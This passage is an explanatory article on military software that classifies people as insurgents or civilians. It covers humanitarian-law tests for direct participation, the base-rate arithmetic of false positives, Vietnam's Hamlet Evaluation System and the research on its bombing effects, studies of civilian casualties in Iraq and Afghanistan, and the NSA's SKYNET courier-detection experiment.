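# Military AI that sorts insurgents from civilians: accuracy, wrongful targeting and oversight

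## What separates an insurgent from a civilian, in law and in statistics

Armed forces that fight insurgents use software to help them decide whom and what to attack. The software analyses drone video, satellite images, phone records and intercepted messages, and suggests, for example, that a phone may belong to a commander or that a building may hold weapons. The practice dates back to the computed village ratings of the Vietnam War and continues in the targeting systems of the 2020s. An insurgent is a member of an organised armed group that fights a government or an intervening force. The term is military and political, and does not determine a person's legal status. Insurgents rarely wear uniforms and they live among people who take no part in the fighting, so mislabelling someone can lead to a civilian's death even when the weapon lands where its crew aimed it.

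Judging software that sorts insurgents from civilians requires both law and statistics. The law of war defines whom a force may attack, and the statistics of classification are used to work out how many of the people a system flags are correctly labelled.

### Whom a force may attack

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, rests on the principle of distinction, which requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from fighters at all times and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. An attack on a military target can be lawful even if it kills civilians, provided that the civilian harm the attacker expects is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Mistaken identity is a different problem because the attacker targets a civilian, believing them to be a fighter.

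The two 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". None of these treaties defines direct participation. They also leave it unclear who counts as a civilian in a war between a government and rebels. A draft article would have excluded members of organised armed groups from the definition of civilians, but the negotiators dropped it in a late effort to simplify the text. The treaties therefore don't settle whether a rebel fighter is a civilian, whom soldiers may attack only while he takes a direct part in hostilities, or is more like a soldier, whom the enemy may attack even while he sleeps.

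*Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) draws on five meetings that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts. It describes two ways in which people outside a state's forces lose their protection from direct attack. The first is to take on a "continuous combat function", a lasting role in an armed group that involves preparing, commanding or carrying out acts of fighting. People in that role are no longer civilians, and the other side may attack them at any time until they give it up. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can qualify before taking part in any fighting. The second is to commit a specific hostile act while remaining a civilian. Protection then lapses during the act, the preparations for it, and the journey there and back. The preparations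 need not come immediately before the act. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack the next day counts, but buying or smuggling weapons for no particular attack generally does not.

For an act to count as direct participation it must pass three tests at once:

1. **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
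2. **Direct causation.** The harm follows from the act in one causal step, or from a concrete, coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
3. **Belligerent nexus.** The design of the act is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

The words about coordinated operations matter because few people in a modern attack cause the harm alone. In a drone strike, Melzer counts the person who marks the target, the crew who collect the data and whoever fires the missile as direct participants. Being indispensable is neither necessary nor sufficient for direct participation. Every army needs food and money to fight, and if everyone who supplied them were a lawful target, civilians would have little protection.

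### Farmer, driver, cook, tax collector, lookout

A farmer who keeps a rifle against thieves, or even fires it at soldiers looting his house, is defending himself and stays protected from attack. If he takes the rifle to an ambush, he loses that protection when he sets out, at the latest, and regains it once he has hidden the weapon and gone back to his own affairs. If he has a standing role as a fighter for an armed group, he is a lawful target even while working in his field.

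A driver who brings ammunition to a firing position at the front takes a direct part in the fighting, but one who carries it from a factory to a port does not. That second truck is still a lawful target, though an attacker must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm. A driver who does not know that his vehicle contains a bomb also remains protected as a civilian.

A cook who feeds the fighters remains a civilian, even in their camp during a battle, because cooking does not harm the enemy in one causal step. A tax collector also remains a civilian because his work counts as financial and administrative support. The government may arrest and try him, but it may not attack him unless he also does something that amounts to fighting, even if the money he raises buys all the fighters' ammunition. Both the cook and the tax collector run a higher risk of dying as bystanders because they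 work near lawful targets.

The reverse case is a lookout who is paid once to watch a road during an ambush. His link to the group is the weakest of all, but he is a lawful target during the ambush, even if it would have succeeded without him. He is a civilian again the next morning. His motive is irrelevant because the nexus test concerns the purpose of the act.

### Why the Red Cross test is disputed

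The *Interpretive Guidance* does not bind states, and Melzer records in its footnotes where the experts disagreed, including over people who build improvised bombs. Melzer treats planting a bomb as direct participation and assembling or storing it in a workshop as indirect, but some experts thought the bomb-maker's work could already be part of a particular attack. Another objection is that the rule on cooks gives an advantage to the side without uniforms. Insurgents may attack a cook enlisted in a government's army whatever his duties, because he is a member of its armed forces, while the insurgents' own cook is a civilian.

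The rule on repeat offenders is also controversial. A civilian loses protection during each spell of fighting and regains it afterwards, a pattern known as the "revolving door". Israel's High Court of Justice took a harder line in 2006, holding that a civilian who has joined a terrorist organisation and commits a chain of hostile acts, with short rests between them, has no immunity during the rests. Melzer defends the revolving door because soldiers cannot reliably establish that someone who is doing nothing hostile now has fought repeatedly before and means to do so again, and a rule that let them act on such guesses would produce wrongful attacks. He made this argument against killing on the basis of predictions years before machine-learning systems were offered for making them.

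The US Department of Defense has not adopted the ICRC's scheme, and *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts it with the approach in the department's *Law of War Manual*, the official legal guidance for American forces. New technology also creates problems for the scheme. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes a civilian who starts an autonomous hacking system and walks away. Because the system chooses the steps that cause the harm, the civilian's act fails the "one causal step" test, and the person who launched the attack is put in the same class as a weapons researcher.

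These disputes affect what evidence software must look for. A force that may attack anyone belonging to an armed group needs evidence of affiliation, which leaves traces in phone records and travel, while one that follows the ICRC needs evidence of what the person does for the group. Melzer rules out "abstract affiliation, family ties" and similar criteria because they are prone to error and abuse. The ICRC's narrower test protects more people but is much harder to apply from the air.

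### Doubt, and the duty to verify

Article 50 of the First Additional Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Melzer extends the rule to conflicts with rebels, and applies it both to doubt about whether someone belongs to a group's fighting wing and to doubt about whether a civilian's conduct amounts to fighting. He requires the certainty that a force can reasonably achieve given its intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to its own troops or to civilians, rather than the proof required in a criminal trial.

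For years the United States rejected the rule. The Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, flatly denied that customary law presumes anyone to be a civilian and warned that such a presumption would reward fighters who hide among civilians. The department reversed its position in 2023. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, announced a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

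In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, objected to the new American wording. They read it as a starting assumption that everyone is a civilian, which soldiers must disprove before each attack, and they fear that it will make troops hesitate. They point out that the negotiators of 1977 deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the article on persons, and that the duty to consider someone a civilian arises only where there is doubt. Britain applies it only to "substantial doubt". Another contribution to the same series notes that commanders have no clear indication of what is enough to overcome the presumption. An analysis in Lawfare adds that nobody now claims that any doubt at all forbids an attack. Doubt comes in degrees, and at some point there is too much of it for an attack to be in good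 faith.

The disagreement matters for a system that screens a whole population. If people are presumed to be protected, each flagged person needs positive evidence specific to him or her. If the rule only settles evenly balanced cases, an officer might argue that a high score had already removed the doubt and the rule did not apply. The strength of that argument depends on the probability that a person with a high score is an insurgent, which is a matter of arithmetic.

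Whichever reading prevails, attackers have a separate duty to do everything feasible to verify a target before an attack, and to cancel or suspend the attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The force's own rules of engagement usually set how sure a soldier must be in a given operation.

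### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A classifier is a program that learns from past examples to sort new ones. Its developers collect records of people whose status they believe they know, and label each person "insurgent" or "civilian". They describe each person by measurable features, such as how often their phone changes SIM card or how many nights it spends away from home. Training adjusts the weight of each feature until the people labelled insurgent tend to receive higher scores than the others. The program can then score someone who was not in those records. Unless the developers have checked the scores against known outcomes, a score of 0.9 only ranks a person above someone with 0.8, and can't be assumed to mean a 90% chance that the person is an insurgent.

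People choose the threshold, the score above which the system flags someone. The scores of insurgents and civilians always overlap to some extent, because some insurgents live quietly and some civilians travel at odd hours and keep several phones. Raising the threshold therefore spares more civilians but misses more insurgents. Better data or a better model can reduce both kinds of error, but for a given model, changing the threshold reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

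How far to trust a flag depends on three quantities. Let *s* be the share of insurgents whom the system catches, *f* the false positive rate (the share of all civilians whom it wrongly flags), and *p* the base rate (the share of insurgents in the screened population). The precision, meaning the share of flagged people who really are insurgents, is then

precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

Suppose a region has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 10,000 are insurgents, so that *p* is 1%. A system that flags 90% of insurgents and wrongly flags 1% of civilians would list 9,000 insurgents and 9,900 of the 990,000 civilians. Its precision would be 9,000 / 18,900, or about 48%, so more than half of the people on the list would be civilians.

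The same system correctly classifies 98.9% of the population, or 9,000 insurgents and 980,100 civilians. A developer could truthfully advertise that figure, but a program that flagged nobody would be correct for 99%, because 99% of the adults are civilians. Overall accuracy is close to worthless when the group being sought is rare, and a claimed accuracy for a targeting system means little unless the developer states what it is a percentage of.

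Moving the threshold in the same imaginary region might give results like these:

| Threshold | Insurgents caught | Insurgents missed | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,500 (95%) | 500 | 49,500 (5%) | 16% |
| Middle | 9,000 (90%) | 1,000 | 9,900 (1%) | 48% |
| High | 6,000 (60%) | 4,000 | 990 (0.1%) | 86% |

A commander under pressure to produce targets will want the settings higher up the table, which give longer lists. Even the strictest setting puts nearly a thousand civilians on the list.

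The base rate affects precision just as strongly, and engineers don't control it. At the middle threshold, with only 1,000 insurgents in the million, the system flags 900 of them along with 9,990 civilians, and precision falls to about 8%. With 100,000 insurgents, it rises to about 91%. So a system that works tolerably in a district full of fighters will fail when a force extends the same software to a quiet district. Screening a narrower group, such as a commander's known contacts, raises the base rate, but identifying that group requires earlier intelligence, which has its own errors.

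By the same arithmetic, a second check on the 18,900 names would keep 8,100 insurgents and only 99 civilians if it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently. Precision would rise to almost 99%. If the second check relies on the same phone records and produces the same false matches from coincidences, it may remove hardly anyone. A second analyst adds little by reviewing the same misleading pattern, and it does not help if an officer merely approves what the screen shows, a habit known as automation bias.

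All these figures assume that somebody knows each person's real status. In the example it is known because the example is invented. In a war, the labels come from earlier intelligence, from interrogations and informers, and the classifier learns any mistakes that analysts made in the training data. Testing the system against labels from the same source will not reveal those mistakes. A strike usually doesn't settle a person's status either, because often nobody investigates who the dead were.

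### Between the sensor and the strike

This kind of software is usually part of a decision-support system, which makes recommendations while people formally make the decisions. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand. It separates intelligence processing, which turns raw data into a picture of events, from target nomination, which proposes particular people or places to attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) similarly distinguishes systems that gather and display battlefield data from systems that suggest what to do about it.

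Systems that sharpen awareness of the battlefield are harder to separate from systems that nominate targets in practice than on paper. Drinkall puts Titan, a US Army truck fitted with AI software by the company Palantir, in the first group, whereas Wood and colleagues put it in the second. Wood and colleagues note that both kinds of system can make the same mistakes at the same rate. A mistake is more serious in a nomination because the output is a candidate for a strike. But a wrong label that enters as background intelligence can reach the same officer who receives nominations a few steps later, and by then it looks like an established fact.

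Sensors record objects, movements and contacts. A camera can show a long thin object in a man's hands, and phone network records can show that two handsets spent the night in one compound. Legal status depends on function and conduct, which neither source measures. An insurgent commander's cook and his bodyguard sleep in the same place, travel on the same days and call the same numbers, but only the bodyguard has a combat function. The group's tax collector visits hundreds of households and meets senior figures, so a system that scores people by their contacts is likely to rank him high. A lookout who makes one phone call before an ambush will probably not appear at all. Words are little better as evidence. Wood and colleagues warn that software trained on too little local speech may flag a harmless regional expression as suspect.

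The label "insurgent" can hide the difference. If the developers' examples of "insurgents" were people associated with the group in any capacity, the classifier has learned to find association, and flagging a cook or tax collector counts as correct. Suppose that 3,000 of the 9,000 insurgents whom the imaginary system flagged correctly are such people. Its measured precision is still 48%, but under the ICRC's test only 6,000 of the 18,900 people on the list, about 32%, are people a force may attack at any time.

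## Vietnam: bombing guided by computed village ratings

During the Vietnam War, the United States used a computer to rate the security of hamlets across South Vietnam, and planners consulted the ratings when choosing where to bomb. The insurgents were the Viet Cong, a communist movement fighting the American-backed government in Saigon. Many were part-time guerrillas who operated close to their own villages, and outsiders needed local help to tell them from other villagers. Each rating covered a whole hamlet, a cluster of homes within a larger village, so a guerrilla and the family next door received the same rating.

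### How the computer graded a hamlet

In October 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, asked the Central Intelligence Agency for a computerised measure of progress in the countryside. Belcher, in *Sensing, Territory, Population*, traces the idea to a paper reporting system that the US Marines had developed the year before. The Hamlet Evaluation System was working by the spring of 1967 and ran until 1973. At first, American advisers posted to each district used their own judgement to grade hamlets from A to E. Two studies in 1968 showed that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, and the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective measure.

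From July 1969 the advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some every month and most every quarter. They worked with South Vietnamese officials, who visited hamlets and interviewed residents. Few advisers spoke much Vietnamese, as Belcher points out, so an answer had usually passed through an official or interpreter before an American coded it for the computer. Nobody collected answers for hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled outright, which made up about 3% of the monthly records.

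Two economists, Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed what the computer did with the answers. The designers had sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group the program started from the assumption that a hamlet was equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). It then applied Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A table gave the probability of each answer in a hamlet of each class, and the program multiplied these probabilities together:

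P(class | answers) ∝ P(answer 1 | class) × P(answer 2 | class) × …

After rescaling the five results to add up to one, it converted them into a single number:

score = 5·P(A) + 4·P(B) + 3·P(C) + 2·P(D) + 1·P(E)

In an invented example, the question is whether armed guerrillas entered the hamlet at night, and the table puts the chance of a "yes" at 5% in an A hamlet, 20% in a B, 50% in a C, 70% in a D and 90% in an E. The score starts at 3, the midpoint, and a single "yes" lowers it to about 2.1. Multiplying in this way treats each answer as separate evidence, so if three questions reflect the same night visit, the program counts it three times.

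The tables were guesswork. To fill in one group's table, the designers sent field officers a survey that began "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' estimates varied widely, and according to the working-paper version of Dell and Querubin's study (2016), the probabilities often did not sum to one. The designers discarded estimates more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest.

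The program then rounded each of the 19 scores to the nearest whole number and merged them, two or three at a time, by fixed rules. For pairs, it averaged the two rounded scores and rounded down. For example, scores of 4.7 and 4.49 became 5 and 4, and the result was 4, or B. If the second score had been 4.5, both would have become 5 and the result would have been an A. Planners received only the final whole number for each hamlet. The computer never printed or saved the fractions.

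### From rating to air strike

More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence, and corps commanders planned most of these in advance against a quota of flights. Until 1968 a planner had to answer a detailed set of questions before allocating a flight, but the military cut this procedure down as the air war grew. The hamlet rating was one of several considerations, including enemy movements and the position of friendly troops. The rating system would now be called a decision-support system, since planners could bomb a hamlet rated A or spare one rated D.

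The weapons were too inaccurate to single out guerrillas. Half the bombs from an F-105, a common aircraft, landed more than 447 feet from the target. The rules of engagement let American forces attack a village without warning if fire had come from its vicinity. They could also target a village whose people they believed were feeding the Viet Cong, though they were supposed to warn the villagers and, "whenever possible", get a South Vietnamese official's approval. Under the Red Cross test, a civilian who gives food to fighters does not lose protection from attack. In a later survey of generals who had commanded in Vietnam, only 19% said that troops had carefully followed the rules of engagement throughout the chain of command before the My Lai massacre became public in November 1969.

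### Hamlets on either side of a rounding point

A simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets would not show the effect of bombing, because planners sent aircraft where they thought the insurgency was strong or growing. The bombed hamlets would probably have had more guerrillas in any case. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, an analysis of the same ratings, found that the killing of civilians on the ground also depended on how far each side controlled an area.

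Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by comparing hamlets whose scores fell just either side of a rounding threshold. Two hamlets with scores of 4.4999 and 4.5001 were alike in everything the questionnaire measured, but after rounding, planners could see the first rated B and the second rated A. If the first was then bombed more often, the label was the likely reason, and later differences between the two could be attributed to the bombing.

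The comparison required the fractions that the computer had discarded when it rounded the scores. Dell and Querubin found the probability tables among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an army base in Washington. The answers to the questions had survived on data tapes, which would probably have been destroyed if not for a court case involving IBM, the computer's maker. Dell and Querubin ran the answers through the tables and reproduced every rounded score, so they could measure how far each hamlet had been from the nearest line. Their sample included about 12,200 hamlets, each counted only the first time it came close to a line.

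They checked in several ways whether hamlets just above and just below a line were alike. Neither earlier bombing nor Viet Cong attacks going back to 1964 changed abruptly at the lines. An adviser could hardly have moved a hamlet across a line on purpose, because the probability tables were classified and nobody saw the fractional scores. The most persuasive check comes from 1969, when the military computed the scores as a trial but did not circulate them. That year, hamlets just below a line were no more likely to be bombed afterwards than those just above it.

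Once planners could see the ratings, a lower grade made a hamlet more likely to be hit, on average. Air or artillery fire struck in or near a hamlet's populated area in 28% of months in an average quarter. Falling just below the line between two grades raised that share by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, and by an average of 4.4 points over the rest of the American war. The size of the jump depended on the grades. The monthly chance of a strike rose from about 5% for the lowest A hamlets to 10% for the highest Bs, and from about 55% for the lowest Ds to nearly 75% for the highest Es. There was no jump between C and D, where the chance was around 50% on both sides of the line. Dell and Querubin found no sign that the rating directly affected the use of ground troops, naval forces or development teams, so they attribute the later differences between hamlets mainly to air strikes.

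### What the bombing did

Bombing strengthened the insurgency and weakened the government. The table gives Dell and Querubin's estimates of the effect of moving a hamlet from no bombing to the average amount, which meant strikes in about a quarter of months.

| Outcome | Sample average | Change with average bombing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 |
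| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Households active in non-communist civic organisations | 29% | −13 |

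These figures are imprecise. The label changed bombing by only 4.4 points, and Dell and Querubin scaled up the resulting differences about sixfold to describe an average amount of bombing. This assumes that each additional month of strikes does roughly the same harm. The margins of error are also wide. For guerrilla squads, the standard error implies a range from about 5 to 49 points, and the estimates for attacks and civic organisations fall just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. The direction of the effects is much better supported than their size, because most of the separate measures of security and government point the same way.

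Guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so their growth suggests that the Viet Cong gained new recruits and did not just bring in fighters from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin found little effect on neighbouring hamlets, and it was in the same direction as in the bombed ones, so the Viet Cong did not lose strength nearby either. The results also contradict a popular theory among American strategists at the time that bombing would drive peasants into cities, where the government could control them. The estimated effect on hamlet population was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

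Grievance is the most likely explanation. Poverty might also have pushed people into the insurgency, but the economic damage appeared later and was harder to detect than the loss of security. One fighter told an interviewer that immediately after an American bomb killed his fiancée, he decided to go south and fight. Stories like his show that grievance led some people to fight, but they don't show how common this was.

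Bombing lowered a hamlet's security, the poorer answers lowered its next score, and the lower score made further bombing more likely. A hamlet that had narrowly missed an A could deteriorate within a few quarters until it deserved its B or worse. Anyone who checked the rating against later conditions would have concluded that it had been accurate, even though the strikes it encouraged had helped cause those conditions.

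The advisers who filled in the questionnaire were part of the war effort, so they might have hidden Viet Cong activity to suggest that bombing worked, or exaggerated it to justify more. Dell and Querubin therefore checked other records. American units fought more often near the more heavily bombed hamlets as the war went on, and in opinion surveys, people just below the lines reported more Viet Cong terrorism and thought less of their police. South Vietnamese staff also kept up the questionnaire for a year after the Americans left, and the effect of bombing on security that year was not statistically different from before.

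The study measures the effect of bombing a place because its score fell on one side of a nearly arbitrary cutoff, not how often anyone mistook a civilian for a guerrilla. A hamlet's security rating might have been accurate and still have been a poor reason to bomb the people in it. Official counts of enemy dead can't be used to estimate how often civilians were misidentified, because they mixed civilians with fighters and exaggerated the total. The quantities that matter for a system that labels individuals, such as its false positive rate, remain unknown for Vietnam.

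The estimates apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of the score. Planners would have bombed an important target whatever its rating if they had detailed intelligence about it, and such strikes may have had different effects. Dell and Querubin consider their results most relevant where a force expands its bombing faster than its intelligence gathering.

### Marines and soldiers across a boundary

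Dell and Querubin also compared the Marine Corps' way of fighting with the Army's. The Marines commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions, and the Army commanded the region to its south. The Marines placed small units in villages, trained local militias, and built schools and clinics. The Army relied on large sweeps and heavy firepower. In the districts it took over from the Marines in 1967, 88% of its artillery rounds were for "harassment and interdiction", fired at an area without a specific target.

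The comparison covered 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary between the regions. Before the Marines arrived, Viet Cong attacks had been about equally common on both sides. Under the Marines, a hamlet was 56 percentage points less likely to have an armed Viet Cong presence and 48 points less likely to suffer an attack. Schooling and health care were also better on the Marines' side. But the Viet Cong's political branch was just as active there, and the two sides did not differ by a statistically significant amount on a combined index of security.

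Residents of the Marines' region were 16 points more likely to say that they liked Americans and 38 points more likely to call the American presence beneficial. This evidence is weaker because Dell and Querubin had to compare places up to 100 kilometres from the boundary, as only 13 of the surveyed hamlets lay within 25 kilometres of it.

The Army and the Marines, on either side of the boundary, differed in more than strategy. For example, Marine officers could spend a whole year in combat posts, while Army officers spent six months. Recruits' test scores and racial make-up were similar, which makes strategy the most plausible cause of the difference in outcomes. But the comparison cannot show which part of the Marines' approach mattered, or whether that approach was better than staying out of the war.

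### Civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan

The Vietnam study measures bombing but not the number of civilians killed. Research on later wars comes closer to measuring the effect of civilian deaths. *Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2010) tracked Iraq's 104 districts weekly from February 2004 to February 2009. It took civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, a group that compiles press, hospital and morgue reports, and insurgent attacks from American military logs, which recorded 168,730 of them. Insurgent attacks in a district rose after the American-led Coalition killed civilians there and fell after insurgents killed civilians while attacking Coalition or government targets. Both effects faded in less than four weeks.

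Condra and Shapiro base their causal claim on the argument that, after allowing for the general level of violence, the remaining variation in deaths is close to random. Whether a stray round hits someone depends largely on who happens to be in its path. The number of insurgent attacks in a district was strongly correlated from one week to the next (0.95), while the number of deaths caused by the Coalition was almost uncorrelated (0.04). This is a weaker basis for a causal claim than the rounding in Vietnam, because units that fight more aggressively could both kill more civilians and provoke more attacks.

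They attribute the pattern to residents' willingness to share information. Coalition forces had ample firepower but needed residents to tell them who the insurgents were and where they slept. After civilians are killed, their neighbours can stop talking, which takes far less commitment than joining a militia, and one missing tip can prevent a raid. The theory implied that the effect should be strongest in districts where Sunnis and Shias lived together, because no single militia could police what people said. The 2010 draft reported that pattern. But Shapiro (2014), in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, summarised the version published in 2012 as finding no reaction against the Coalition in mixed areas and none against the insurgents in Sunni areas. The overall result is therefore more reliable than any claim about which districts drove it.

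In 2010 the military's records of tips were still classified. After the records were released, Shaver and Shapiro (2021) found in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* that Coalition forces received fewer tips after government forces killed civilians, which directly supports the information theory. Similarly, Wright, Condra and colleagues found in *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing* that Afghans responded to abuse by insurgents by giving intelligence to the security forces.

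In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro matched Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence. They estimated that a typical incident in which international forces killed civilians led to six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. The increase built up slowly, which they read as a sign of revenge. They found no comparable long-run effect in Iraq, which is consistent with the response there having disappeared within a month.

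Lyall, Blair and Imai, in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013), studied attitudes in 204 villages in five mainly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan, the heartland of the Taliban insurgency. Because asking people directly whom they supported would have been dangerous and unreliable, the researchers asked for opinions of a policy and told some respondents, chosen at random, that the Taliban or the international force backed it. The difference in approval measured support for each side. People who had suffered harm from the international force supported it less and the Taliban more, but harm from the Taliban did not shift support the other way. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that Afghans informed on abusive insurgents, unless people will report a dangerous neighbour without coming to favour the foreigners who receive the report.

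### When force reduced attacks

Other studies have found that force reduced violence, even when the attackers made no attempt to spare civilians. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that it had not. He argued that the shelling was close to random because drunken crews often fired at irregular intervals. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others.

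In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), Johnston and Sarbahi examined American drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas between 2007 and 2011. Strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks, and with fewer killings of tribal elders. The study compared changes within the same areas over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between places but cannot fully remove the influence of whatever intelligence prompted a strike in a particular week. Johnston and Sarbahi also lacked the data to test whether strikes helped militants recruit.

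The drone result can be reconciled with the others because the studies measured different effects. Johnston and Sarbahi measured the net effect of strikes, including those that killed commanders or forced militants into hiding, while the studies of Iraq and Afghanistan measured the effect of killing civilians. A campaign can reduce attacks overall even if each civilian death offsets part of that reduction. In Vietnam, strikes guided by a coarse rating and little other intelligence probably disrupted too few guerrillas to offset the resentment they caused.

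The result in Chechnya is harder to explain because random shelling does not disrupt any particular group. Fear may have worked there because villagers had some power to keep insurgents away, or because the Russian army's control left them no safe way to help the rebels. Vietnamese villagers could not force out armed guerrillas, so turning against the Viet Cong would not have protected them from the next raid. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

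Local beliefs about the victims may also matter. Condra and Shapiro cite research finding that the effect of Israel's demolition of Palestinian houses on later suicide attacks depended on whether residents saw the punishment as justified. If that holds for air strikes, killing a man whom his neighbours know to be a fighter will provoke less anger than killing one they know to be a farmer. A strike on a civilian wrongly labelled an insurgent would then leave the insurgents as strong as before and give the neighbours a reason to help them.

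## SKYNET: scoring phone users in Pakistan

By 2012 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, was trying to score individual phone users, whereas the hamlet ratings in Vietnam had given a guerrilla and his neighbours the same grade. The agency's SKYNET program searched the records of about 55 million phones in Pakistan for users whose travel and calls resembled those of al-Qaeda's couriers. In the same years, American drones were attacking al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters in the country's tribal areas.

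Most public knowledge of the program comes from the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of 20 slides subtitled "Courier Detection via Machine Learning". Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides, and the news site The Intercept published them in May 2015. They describe an experiment whose results the NSA's analysts called preliminary.

### Looking for couriers

Couriers carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders, so finding a courier could lead to those leaders. The Intercept (2015) notes that the CIA located Osama bin Laden's hiding place in Pakistan after using calling patterns to track a courier. The NSA's analysts had a handful of phones that they attributed to couriers, and they looked for other people who used phones in similar ways rather than tracing calls outward from known suspects. This method could flag a courier who never phoned another suspect, but it could also flag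 someone with no connection to any insurgent.

The program used metadata, which records who called whom, when, and through which cell tower, but not what they said. The records came from Pakistan's main phone companies, though the slides do not show how the NSA obtained them. The analysts left out phones that had been taken beyond Pakistan and Afghanistan. They counted each pairing of a number and a SIM card as a separate phone, so a person with three SIMs would count three times.

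They computed 80 features for each phone from these records, including its average number of incoming calls a day and the number of different towers it had connected to, which was higher for the couriers than for typical Pakistanis. A second NSA presentation, which The Intercept published on the same day as *SKYNET* (2015), lists further signs: light use with incoming calls only, frequent changes of SIM or handset, switching the phone off, overnight trips and visits to airports. Some searches were much more specific. One slide sketches a courier's route "as described by the targets", and analysts could search for people who travelled to Peshawar every other Sunday, or who had gone from there to Lahore and back in the past month.

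### How the NSA tested the program

The analysts first tried a simple method, averaging the features of the known couriers' phones and scoring every other phone by its closeness to that average. In early trials, the false-positive and false-negative rates were both 10 to 20%. The results became much worse when the analysts compared the couriers' phones only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence allies. The excluded phones had presumably made the task look easier than it was.

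They then turned to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts phones by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone connected to more than 50 towers last month. Each tree is trained on a different random selection of the examples and features. The share of trees that label a phone "courier" can serve as its score. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024), which applied the method to simulated drone flights, used 500 trees with at most five levels of questions each.

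The NSA had data on seven couriers' phones. The analysts held out each one in turn, trained the forest on the other six and on ordinary Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could pick out the held-out phone from 100,000 phones chosen at random. They assumed that all the random phones belonged to innocent people. This had little effect on the test, because even if 100 couriers were using phones in Pakistan, most random samples of 100,000 phones would not include any of theirs.

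At a threshold where it missed half of the couriers, the forest wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones, or 180 in 100,000. To get more training examples, the analysts then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, or 8 phones in 100,000.

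The table shows what these seemingly tiny rates imply for the 55 million phones the NSA meant to scan. The last column assumes, for illustration, that 100 of the phones belonged to couriers. Each method would find 50 of them.

| Method | False alarm rate | False alarms in 55 million phones | Precision with 100 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the average courier, all features | 20% | 11,000,000 | 0.0005% |
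| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| Random forest with extra phones from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1.1% |

The best version would therefore produce a list of 4,450 phones, about 1% of which belonged to couriers. For half the list to be couriers, the forest could raise only 50 false alarms, or about one for every 1.1 million phones. The test counted anyone who was not a courier as a false alarm, so some of the other 4,400 users might have been insurgents of another kind, but the test did not measure how many.

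### What seven phones can show

Even the 0.008% false alarm rate is much less certain than it looks. With only seven couriers, the rate "at a 50% miss rate" is roughly the share of random phones that scored higher than a single courier, the one ranked fourth. A slightly different set of seven could have given a very different figure. The share of couriers caught is just as uncertain. If a system finds four out of seven, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 18% to 90%.

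That calculation also treats the seven as a random sample of all couriers, but they were the ones American intelligence had already identified. More careful couriers may have used their phones differently or not at all. The seven may not have been independent of one another either. A chart in the slides labels four of them "remote comms" and three "local comms", which suggests two groups with shared habits. If one phone from such a group is held out, similar phones remain in the training data and make the held-out phone easier to find.

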